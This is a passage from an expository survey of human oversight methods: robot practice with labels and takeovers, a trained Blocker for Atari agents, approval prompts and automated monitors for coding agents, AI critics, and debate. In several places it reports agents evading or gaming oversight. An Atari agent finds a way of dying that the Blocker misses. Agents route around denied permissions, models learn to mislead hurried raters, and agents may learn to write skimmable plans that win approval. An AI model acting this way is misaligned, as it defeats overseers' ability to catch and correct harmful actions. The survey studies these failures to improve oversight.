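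The value function learns from a reward of −1 for every step except the last, which earns 0 if the attempt succeeds and a large penalty if it fails. When an attempt is going well, the function's prediction is therefore minus the number of steps until success. The prediction drops sharply when the robot makes a mistake that often leads to failure.

The mark depends on the action's advantage, which measures how much better things went than the value function expected. COACH asked human trainers for this kind of judgement, but RECAP calculates it by looking 50 steps ahead:

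$$A = -50 + V(\text{after 50 steps}) - V(\text{now})$$

The robot acts 50 times a second, so this covers one second. Suppose the value function now expects 3,000 more steps until the coffee is ready. A second later, the advantage could be any of the following:

| Expected steps remaining | Advantage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2,900 | +50 | The robot made two seconds' progress in one |
| 2,950 | 0 | It progressed as expected |
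| 3,000 | −50 | It made no progress |
| 4,500 | −1,550 | It dropped the coffee holder |

The value function turns a single label at the end of the attempt into a judgement on every second of it. The quality of these judgements depends on how well the function has been trained. It can detect a dropped coffee holder if its training data included similar accidents that led to delays or failures, but it may miss a new kind of mistake.

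Engineers set a threshold for each task so that about 40% of the data from new attempts counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, the share was only about 10%, because training on demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy. During training, the policy receives "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as part of its input and learns to imitate the action paired with that label. When the robot works, its input includes "Advantage: positive", so the policy produces the kind of action that received this label in training.

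If $\pi_{\text{data}}$ describes how often each action occurs in the recordings, the resulting policy is

$$\pi(a \mid \text{positive}) \propto \pi_{\text{data}}(a)\, P(\text{positive} \mid a).$$

For example, suppose the robot grips cups by the rim in 70% of the recordings and by the body in 30%. Rim grips receive a positive mark 20% of the time and body grips 80%. Multiplying each grip's share by its rate of positive marks gives 0.14 for the rim and 0.24 for the body, so the new policy grips the body 63% of the time. The next round of attempts contains more body grips, and their share can rise further.

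RECAP trains policies only by imitation, which suits large models whose action probabilities are hard to calculate. Amin and colleagues also trained policies on the same laundry data with a version of PPO and with a method that gives poor actions less weight. Both policies folded far fewer items per hour than the RECAP policy. Engineers retrain from the original model in every round to keep the policy from drifting.

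Amin and colleagues mark every human correction as positive, bypassing the value function, because they assume that experts always correct well. This is a strong assumption, since Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrections could be worse than a fully trained policy's own actions. Amin and colleagues also say that taking over disrupts the attempt, that even experts' corrections vary in quality, and that corrections can't improve subtler qualities such as overall speed.

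With PACT, a method from June 2026, average success rose from 58.0% to 82.5%. PACT treats each takeover as a preference for the person's action over the robot's, as Cai and colleagues did in simulated driving. This assumes only that the person's action was better than the robot's, which is a weaker assumption than that it was good in itself. The preference still misleads the learner if the robot's action was better.

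### Thirteen hours of espresso

Amin and colleagues measured success rates and *throughput*, the number of successful attempts per hour. On the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry.

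Some of these gains came without takeovers. For T-shirts and shorts, the robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, and people supplied only outcome labels. Success rose above 90% after the first round, and throughput was 50% higher after the second. In another test, a strict definition of success was enough to remove one specific fault. The earlier policy often failed to fold a shirt with the collar facing up when it started from a particular position. After two rounds of 600 labelled attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

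Assembling cardboard boxes took more human help. Each round had 600 unaided attempts and 360 in which an expert could take over. The success rate rose in both rounds. Throughput fell after the first round but was twice its original level after the second, so measuring only throughput after one round would have made it look as if the method had made the robot worse.

The company also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours straight, and another robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. These runs show that the policies can work for hours, but they are weaker evidence of reliability than the measured trials because Amin and colleagues don't report how many drinks or folds went wrong. People still had to demonstrate each task, label the attempts, correct some of them and put everything back in place between attempts.

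### Ninety-six robots and no further corrections

If every robot needs an expert who can take over, doubling the fleet doubles the number of experts needed. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to end this dependence after an initial period of training. They used two-armed robots made by AgiBot, whose engineers took part in the study. For each of five tasks, they trained a policy first on demonstrations and then on takeovers collected from several robots at once. After that, operators labelled each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene, but provided no more demonstrations or takeovers.

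The robots learned by imitating their own successes. Their failures determined which parts of those successes to practise most:

1. Every successful attempt by any robot goes into a shared store.
2. When an attempt fails, the software takes a clip of up to three seconds, which stops a third of a second before the end of the recording.
3. It searches the successful attempts for stretches in which the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints looked most similar.
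4. It selects the ten best matches, extends each by a second in both directions and makes the actions in them more likely to appear in training.
5. The policy trains on these actions and goes back to the robots.

If one robot lets the lid of a phone box topple over, for instance, the shared policy gets more practice on clips in which other robots placed the lid correctly. Each stored piece of action has a priority, which starts at 0.5. After each search, the software multiplies every priority by 0.88, then adds as much as 1 to the priority of any piece the search found. After one search, a piece found in full rises to 1.44 and a piece the search missed falls to 0.44, so the first appears in training about 3.3 times as often as the second. If the next search gives the same result, the ratio rises to 5.9.

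The method doesn't need a value function, but it assumes that the cause of a failure occurs near the end of the failed attempt. If the robot misplaces a phone case in the first minute, the mistake may only cause trouble when the robot tries to close the lid. The search would then find good examples of closing lids, when the robot needs examples of placing the case correctly.

Yu and colleagues tested each policy in 120 trials on two robots that had supplied no training data. They compared it with their own version of RECAP and with six people who did the tasks by remote control.

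| Task | Robots in training | After corrections | After labels only | RECAP | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% | 95.0% | 90.8% |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% | 91.7% | 82.5% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% | 82.5% | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% | 85.0% | 83.3% |
| Packaging a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

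The gain on flowers amounts to one extra success in 120 trials. On phone packaging, failures fell from 25 to 2, which chance can't plausibly explain. Success on this task also depended on fleet size. When each robot practised for the same length of time, success fell from 79.2% to 50.8% with four robots and to 70.8% with eight, but rose to 86.7% with 16 and 95.0% with 64. Larger fleets also collected more data, so the experiment doesn't show whether a few robots could have done as well by practising for longer.

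The search for matching clips was essential. When Yu and colleagues turned it off in a test with 16 robots, so that the policy imitated all successes equally, the success rate for phone packaging fell from 79.2% at the start of training to 64.2%. Three other changes to the settings, such as updating the robots' policy five times as often, also left the success rate below its starting level. A company that adopted the method would need to test each new policy before sending it to the fleet.

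### Did labels beat corrections?

RECAP used further takeovers and still did worse on all five tasks, but this is weak evidence that robots learn better from labels than from corrections, because RECAP had far less data. For phone packaging, Yu and colleagues trained it on 458 new attempts, alongside the data from the earlier correction stage, whereas one day's run with 96 robots produced 9,834 attempts. They also ran RECAP for only one round and replaced its value function with a smaller one for each task. In the experiments by Amin and colleagues, a second round had further raised the success rate on box assembly.

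Yu and colleagues also tested human-gated DAgger with more robots supplying takeovers. Between the eight-robot and 16-robot runs, its result rose from 65.0% to 67.5% on phone packaging but fell from 80.0% to 63.3% on stool assembly. The researchers suggest that operators may not have been able to monitor so many robots, though the data also changed in other ways. These runs started from policies trained only on demonstrations, so they can't be compared directly with the labels-only stage. The study did not test a large fleet that continued to receive corrections from the same starting point as that stage.

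The phone-packaging results show that labels can take over from corrections once a policy is reasonably good. Demonstrations alone gave a success rate of 1.7%. Corrections raised it to 79.2%, and labels then raised it to 98.3%. At a 1.7% success rate, 9,834 attempts would have contained about 160 successes to imitate, compared with almost 7,800 at 79.2%.

A policy that almost never succeeds therefore needs someone to show it what to do. When Luo and colleagues removed both demonstrations and takeovers from HIL-SERL, success fell to zero on all three tasks they tried.

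Corrections become less useful as the robot approaches the skill of its operators. The six people in the fleet study packaged phones successfully in 75.0% of attempts by remote control, with individual rates from 25% to 95%. They would probably do better by hand, but they would have to correct a robot by remote control. Takeovers from an operator who succeeds 25% of the time would be poor training data for a policy that already succeeds 79% of the time, although that operator can still judge correctly whether a box is closed.

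### The work that remains

The three systems need different kinds of human work:

| | HIL-SERL | RECAP | Fleet study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 20–30 demonstrations and examples for the classifier | Demonstrations of the task, after general training on many others | Demonstrations, then takeovers on several robots |
| Actions during practice | Takeovers, falling to zero | Takeovers in some attempts | None |
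| Judging success | A classifier | People | People |
| Resetting the scene | A script or a person | People | People |

The saving in the last column begins late. People controlled the robot for 58% of the recorded frames in the 978 successful phone-packaging attempts that Yu and colleagues collected during the correction stage.

Labels and resets are also a lot of work at this scale. In the 96-robot run, the robots completed 24 attempts a minute, and each attempt needed a label and a reset. If one person needed 30 seconds to do both, the work would keep 12 people busy. Yu and colleagues don't report how many operators they had. On average, only 65 of the 96 robots were moving. Faults accounted for 1.3% of robot time, so most of the idle time probably went on resets and other routine pauses. Software that judges success, like HIL-SERL's classifier, would remove part of this work, but someone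 would still have to take the phone out of the box and put each part back.

A deployed robot may not need artificial resets, because the next customer's order starts the next attempt. But its failures can do more harm. In the fleet study, a dropped charger meant one more failure clip, whereas in a factory it may mean a damaged product. Labels-only learning therefore suits tasks in which the robot already succeeds most of the time, people can judge the result at a glance, and failures do little harm.

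The label also has to cover everything that matters. Yu and colleagues counted a flower arrangement as a failure if the robot moved the vase by more than two centimetres, even if every flower ended up in place. Without that rule, a policy could learn to push the vase around and still get perfect labels. Similarly, a label that records only whether the coffee arrived would not discourage a robot from swinging its arm close to a customer's face.

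Even a good label can't prevent an injury, because it comes after the attempt. HIL-SERL relies partly on a controller that limits how the arm moves on contact, so that the policy can explore without damaging delicate parts. In the 96-robot run, operators monitored safety throughout, although they no longer corrected the robots. Hardware or software faults affected 22 of the 96 robots that day, and training on successful attempts can't prevent a joint from failing. The person watching for such dangers has to notice them and stop the robot in time, but doesn't need to know how to pack a phone by remote control.

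## Approving or blocking an agent's actions

People can veto the actions of both robots and software agents. Someone who vetoes an action doesn't have to supply a better one, as they would when taking over. But a person has to judge each action before it takes effect, and agents can act much faster than people can judge.

### Training a program to block

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, wanted an agent to learn Atari games by trial and error without a single catastrophic mistake. They defined a catastrophic action as one that the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A car that is still learning may drive too slowly, for example, but it must never hit a pedestrian. Their scheme works as follows:

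1. The agent proposes an action, and a person sees it before it takes effect.
2. If the action would be catastrophic, she blocks it. The game receives a safe action instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward.
3. Software stores each game state and proposed action, and whether she blocked it.
4. Engineers train a classifier, the Blocker, to predict her decisions.
5. Once the Blocker does well on examples kept out of its training, it replaces her permanently.

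After a block, the agent receives only the penalty and the next screen, so it has to learn from many penalties what to avoid. Because a missed catastrophe is worse than a false alarm, the researchers set the Blocker to block even doubtful actions, as long as the agent could still learn the game.

Two of the researchers watched the agent play at reduced speed, for about four and a half hours per game. They chose catastrophes that a person can prevent at the last moment without any skill at the game. In Pong, for example, the safe action was always "up".

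| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Deaths fell from about 1 in 200 frames to 1 in 10,000 |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

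Road Runner was harder because its catastrophes were more varied and the agent could gain from them. It could replay part of the first level and score more points by dying at the right moment. An early Blocker prevented this until the agent found a way of dying that did not resemble the training examples. The death rate then rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

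Saunders and colleagues also tested whether penalties would be enough once a person had blocked catastrophes in early training. Agents that received penalties but no further blocks never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this happened because the agents forgot what they had learned to avoid. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. When the researchers turned off learning and had the agent always take its most likely action, it no longer attempted catastrophes. Training on past vetoes therefore can't replace live blocking while an agent is still learning.

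### The cost of watching every action

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a Blocker as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time to judge one action, ρ is the number of actions the person sees for each catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours.

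The low total depended on the agent making frequent mistakes. Once it had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, only about one action in 100,000 was catastrophic. Collecting 120 examples of catastrophic actions at that rate would have taken 110 days of watching around the clock. The researchers estimate that Montezuma's Revenge would take at least a year, because an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every dangerous ledge. Reviewing even one million actions at one second each would take about 278 hours, or seven 40-hour weeks.

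A human overseer could save time by watching only when the agent nears an unfamiliar situation, but the program that alerts the overseer must then never miss a new kind of danger. If the task can wait, the program can hold a doubtful action until the overseer has time to judge it.

Robotics researchers have since tried to automate more of the supervisor's work. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that gives the robot a negative reward when a person steps in, so the person's corrections don't have to be nearly optimal. UniIntervene++ trains an intervention agent alongside the robot's policy. This agent learns when to step in, which correction to make and when to hand back control. A person can still take over as a last resort.

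### When should an agent ask?

A language agent that runs commands can usually wait for an answer, so it can ask a human before acting. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an agent that learns when to ask. A trained system, which stays fixed, proposes each action. A small added policy then chooses whether to act or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. The proposed action goes ahead unless the agent asks and the human oversees, in which case the human can replace the action or shut the agent down. The human can't stop an agent that doesn't ask. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forced intervention is impractical or impossible.

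In the tested version, the agent and the human share one reward, which subtracts a large penalty for an unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing. In the first experiment, these were 50, 0.1 and 0.1. If oversight always prevents the unsafe action, asking is worthwhile when the proposed action has more than a 0.4% chance of being unsafe, because 0.4% of 50 is 0.2, the combined penalty for asking and overseeing.

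Their main guarantee is that if the agent improves its own expected return by acting instead of asking in some state, the change can't lower the human's expected return. This holds under two conditions. One is that the game is a *Markov potential game*, in which the two returns can be written as

$$V^{\text{AI}} = \Phi + U^{\text{AI}}(\pi_{\text{H}}), \qquad V^{\text{H}} = \Phi + U^{\text{H}}(\pi_{\text{AI}}).$$

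Φ is a shared term that depends on both policies, and each U depends only on the other player's policy. When the agent switches from asking to acting, $U^{\text{AI}}$ stays the same, so any gain for the agent comes from Φ. The human's return changes by that gain plus the change in $U^{\text{H}}$. The other condition, the ask-burden assumption, is that $U^{\text{H}}$ does not fall when the agent stops asking, which means the human must not benefit privately from being asked. An overseer who stays skilled by answering questions would violate this assumption.

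Both conditions hold when the players share one reward, because anything that helps one also helps the other. The guarantee weakens when their rewards differ. If each player's reward can differ from a shared one by up to κ per step, Overman and Bayati show that the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 40 points, almost as much as the penalty for one unsafe action.

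In the first experiment, an agent crossed a grid on which lava had appeared after its training. When the agent asked and the simulated human oversaw, the human made a random move that avoided the lava. The pair learned to avoid the lava completely, and each intervened in about 28% of steps.

A more realistic experiment used 144 scenarios based on ToolEmu, a test of assistants that use tools. In one scenario, the user asks for a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without specifying the amount or whether to buy or sell. Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the agent and one as the human. Across ten training runs, the agent learned to ask at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones. The model playing the human learned to oversee at 99.8% of risky points and 2.7% of safe ones.

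This shows that two models can learn to coordinate when the reward penalises risky steps taken without oversight. It doesn't establish how well a person would oversee the agent, because a model, which doesn't tire, played the human, and the scenarios guaranteed a safe outcome whenever the agent asked and that model oversaw.

### How people answer approval prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. These high approval rates don't prove that users are careless, since most commands are safe and users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

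Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands in permission prompts. An outside company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study was measuring. During each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

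The testers might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing manual approval with an automated check. But these limitations are unlikely to fully explain such a low rate.

In the Oversight Game, an agent with an inattentive overseer would learn to act alone in cases where asking an attentive one would be worthwhile. If the overseer catches only 13.6% of unsafe actions, asking is worthwhile when 50 × 0.136 × p is greater than 0.2, where p is the probability that the action is unsafe. The threshold for p is then 2.9%, compared with 0.4% if the overseer catches every unsafe action. At a catch rate of 5%, it rises to 8%.

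Many users turn off permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Blockchain News reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, full auto-approval rose from about 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% among users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

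Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that these users interrupt when something seems unusual, so they may have changed how they supervise rather than stopped supervising. They may also interrupt more because they no longer have a prompt to reject, and the figures don't measure how many harmful actions they missed. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, adds that part of the shift to auto-approval may reflect users changing a default setting to suit their preferences.

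Some approval prompts are hard to judge even for a careful reader. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

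In other cases, the information a person needs to judge an action may lie elsewhere in the task, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. An agent might ask to copy customer records into a report, then half an hour later ask to email the report to a supplier. Each request looks reasonable on its own, so a reviewer who has forgotten the first may approve the second and let the agent send customer records to the supplier.

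### Does oversight wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own goals while checking plans, commands and results that arrive faster than they can read them. They stop paying attention, and over time they lose the skills they need to notice mistakes.

The argument builds on what Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice and awareness its operator has when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues cite several newer studies:

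- Cummings and colleagues (2013) studied boredom and distraction in people supervising several unmanned vehicles.
- Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found that experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.
- Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined the loss of skill among doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies.
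- Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) measured weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

The evidence for inattention and shortcuts is fairly strong, and Anthropic's test adds to it. The problem is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites Felt and colleagues (2012), who found that few phone users read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app.

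The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker. It comes largely from other kinds of work, and measurements of brain connectivity during essay writing don't show whether someone would notice a dangerous command. The remedy depends on the problem, since a break may help a tired reviewer, but someone who has lost the skill to review code needs to practise without the agent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both breaks and practice.

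They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is already under way. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that explanations help but can also create unjustified trust, and that no interface fully prevents fatigue in a long session. These replies are persuasive about prompts that appear hundreds of times a day, but less persuasive about occasional, well-timed questions, which people may continue to answer carefully.

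### Tired approvals as training data

Saunders and colleagues could train a Blocker on human decisions because two researchers had watched the games closely. Users' routine approvals are much less reliable labels. If users reject only 13.6% of dangerous commands, 864 of every 1,000 will appear in the logs as acceptable, and a classifier trained to imitate those users will learn to approve dangerous commands.

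*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Rejections can be misleading too. After a user denies permission, an agent will usually look for another way to reach the same result, which is helpful if she objected only to the method but not if she objected to the goal.

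Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. If developers reward an agent for getting approval, it may learn to write confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim. Users would then check less and approve more, which would reinforce that style. Cursor's live training carries part of this risk because it uses users' later reactions to code as a reward, whether or not they have read the code. Mitchell and colleagues cite related evidence on sycophancy but don't test the full loop, so it remains a hypothesis about deployed agents.

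They recommend training on approvals only after checking them against independent measures of how well people are reviewing. One such measure is whether reviewers catch errors planted in the agent's work, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. If a reviewer misses one, her employer can give her a break or retraining, and an engineer could exclude that session's approvals from training. However, this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and reviewers may learn to look only for the errors their employer plants.

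### Asking less often

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes several ways to reduce the number of approval prompts. A product can group related actions, ask for approval of a whole plan, or let the agent work freely in an isolated environment (a *sandbox*) and ask only when an action would affect something outside it. If only six of an agent's 200 actions would do so, the user makes six decisions. Approving a plan requires even fewer, but doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it.

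Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have by default used a language model to review potentially risky actions before they take effect. Unlike the Atari Blocker, which imitates a person's blocks, this model applies written rules. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user takes over the approvals.

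The check blocked 89% of the commands planted in the test, while the testers blocked 13.6%. An earlier version did less well on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misclassified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" proposed code changes hasn't necessarily authorised it to overwrite the project's history.

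OpenAI has also used automated monitoring to decide when a person should check an agent's actions. It describes a monitor that reviews an agent's whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user. In September 2026, the company proposed a similar system for training runs, according to The Indian Express. The system would alert an on-call person and automatically pause the affected run before it caused harm.

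Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

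## Judging work that the reviewer cannot check alone

A careful, rested reviewer can still approve a harmful change to a production system if the fault is too hard for her to see. All the methods so far need someone who can do the task or recognise a good result, and in code review there may be nobody who can do either. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, give the example of a function that ChatGPT wrote to open files only if they are inside a folder called /safedir. It checks that the file's path begins with "/safedir". That works in ordinary use, but the function would also open files in a neighbouring folder called /safedir-old, because that path begins with the same characters.

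A labeller who misses an error in an answer will rate the answer as good, and the reward model will then train on her mistaken rating. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that RLHF can also raise the error rate of people who judge a model's answers in a hurry. The problem of supervising systems more able than their supervisors is known as *scalable oversight*.

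### A critic trained on planted bugs

One approach gives the reviewer a second model that looks for faults. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's critique. McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, later built CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that quotes lines of code and comments on their faults.

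Training a critic with human comparisons seems circular, because a contractor who can't find a bug can't easily tell whether a critique has found it. The researchers solved this by having contractors plant the bugs themselves:

1. A contractor takes code that ChatGPT wrote and inserts a subtle bug.
2. She describes the bug as if she had caught it in review.
3. She checks that an existing critic misses it in at least one of three attempts. If the critic finds it every time, she tries a trickier bug.
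4. She ranks three critiques by models alongside her own description, and notes which ones catch the bug and which invent problems.
5. Engineers train a reward model on the rankings, then train the critic with PPO to earn a high score.

The critic is trained with the same method InstructGPT used to train an assistant. Contractors agreed with one another more often when they had a known bug to look for. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

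McAleese and colleagues compared the critic with contractors from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. In a third condition, contractors started from the critic's comments and could delete, edit or add to them.

The critic caught far more planted bugs than the contractors did alone, and raters preferred its critiques to theirs more than 80% of the time. The gap was smaller for mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, which were easier because a person had already caught each one. On these mistakes, raters preferred the critic's review to an unaided contractor's in 62.8% of cases, and preferred the joint review to the unaided contractor's in 60.4%.

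The joint reviews were about as thorough as the critic's and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, though more than reviews by contractors alone. Contractors often deleted the critic's comments but less often added their own, so they mainly helped by filtering out bad ones. McAleese and colleagues think unaided contractors missed bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know particular software libraries.

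The critic also found problems in ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a labeller had rated "flawless". A second person who read the critic's objections agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second labeller gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The comparison favours the critic somewhat, because the 24% covers only answers it had objected to, and because a persuasive objection can lower a rating even when it is wrong.

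In another test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running the code. Critiques did not help them significantly. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution, while the critic had only one to find the bug in the wrong solution. The researchers suspect this difference in compute explains the result.

### What a false alarm costs

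A critic that makes more claims catches more bugs and also raises more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques for each answer and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model's score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}.$$

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. With λ = 0.1, the shorter critique ranks higher, with a total of 1.2 against 0.9. With λ = 0.3, the longer one ranks higher, with 1.9 against 1.6.

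The researchers did not know which balance between missed bugs and false alarms would produce the best training labels. In an invented example, 30 of 100 answers contain a serious bug. A reviewer working alone finds half the bugs and raises no false alarms, so 15 bad answers receive good labels. With a critic, she misses only 5 bugs, but its criticism also leads her to mark 10 sound answers as faulty. Both sets have 15 wrong labels, so it is hard to tell which is better for training by counting mistakes.

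Training on the first set rewards code whose bugs are hard to see. The second set does the most damage if its false alarms follow a pattern. For example, if the critic always objects to code that doesn't handle some unlikely event, the assistant will learn to write cluttered code. In the /safedir example, CriticGPT caught the security hole but also complained that the function opened files only for reading, although nobody had asked for a function that writes to them.

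OpenAI later built a code reviewer for everyday use in Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that the best balance depends on who reads the critique. When OpenAI trains models to write code, its automated checks aim to catch as many mistakes as possible, even at the cost of false alarms. The reviewer for developers has the opposite priority, because people stop using a tool that keeps interrupting them for nothing. If p is the chance that a comment is correct, the reviewer should make it only when

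$$p \times \text{saving} - \text{cost of checking} - (1-p) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

is positive. Suppose a comment takes 10 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 20. If the bug would cost an hour to fix later, the comment is worthwhile when p is above 37.5%. If it would cost only 15 minutes, p has to be above 86%.

CriticGPT mostly reviewed short pieces of code. The newer reviewer can search the whole project and run the code, and in tests this helped it find more critical problems with fewer false alarms. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI. At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. For changes written entirely by Codex, the figure was 46%. These figures don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed, and an author may act on a comment that is wrong. Trębacz and colleagues also warn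 that teams may start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety.

### Summarising a book without reading it

A reviewer can also oversee work that is too long to check as a whole by splitting it into parts small enough to judge. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried this with novels that averaged more than 100,000 words and take many hours to read. Software cut each book into passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarised them. The model then summarised groups of these summaries, and so on until one was left. If each round cut the text to a tenth of its length, three rounds would reduce 100,000 words to 100.

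At every level, labellers wrote or compared summaries of a text short enough to read in full, and engineers trained the model by imitation and then by RLHF. Wu and colleagues estimate that labels from people who had read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much each.

Two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which the model had not seen in training, and rated summaries of them from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and just over 15% received a 5. On average, its summaries were significantly worse than those written by people, and they often read like lists of events.

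Summaries of whole books also received lower ratings than the summaries at any single step. One reason is that labellers judged each summary only against the text in front of them, so a later summary that faithfully repeated an earlier mistake deserved a good rating. If each of three rounds preserved 90% of the important points, only 73% would reach the final summary. Training on the higher levels did not solve this, since a model trained only on the opening passages of books and their combined summary did about as well as one trained on every level.

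Some mistakes cannot be detected from a single passage. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model, which saw only that passage, mistook this for a marriage proposal. In a mystery, a detail may become important only 200 pages later. Splitting the book into passages does make errors easier to trace, since a reader who doubts a claim can follow it through the summaries to the original text.

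Similarly, a code reviewer who checks two functions separately may approve both without noticing that one returns a distance in metres that the other treats as feet. Splitting a review therefore works best when the parts have few connections, or when someone also checks how they fit together.

### Listening to two models argue

In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable models defend opposite answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. If one model claims that the /safedir function is secure, the other can point to /safedir-old. The judge then only has to check that path, rather than think of every way to attack the function.

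Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people in five experiments, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technical subject, such as mirror life, and then chose again after receiving help. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements over three turns of up to 100 words. In another condition, a single copy argued for one statement, which was false half the time, and the participant could question the model.

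| Help from models | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, with several judges' votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after a debate is statistically significant, but it started below chance. With about 100 people in each condition, the margin of error is roughly 10 points, so 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. The result for voting is more encouraging, though Carro and colleagues calculated it by regrouping answers they had already collected. Letting the judges discuss the debate first did not improve it further.

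Judges were also more often correct when they were confident. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of judgements after a debate were correct, compared with 75% of those in which the judge was at least 85% confident. Engineers could train on only the confident judgements, but they would have to collect about 3.6 judgements for each one they kept.

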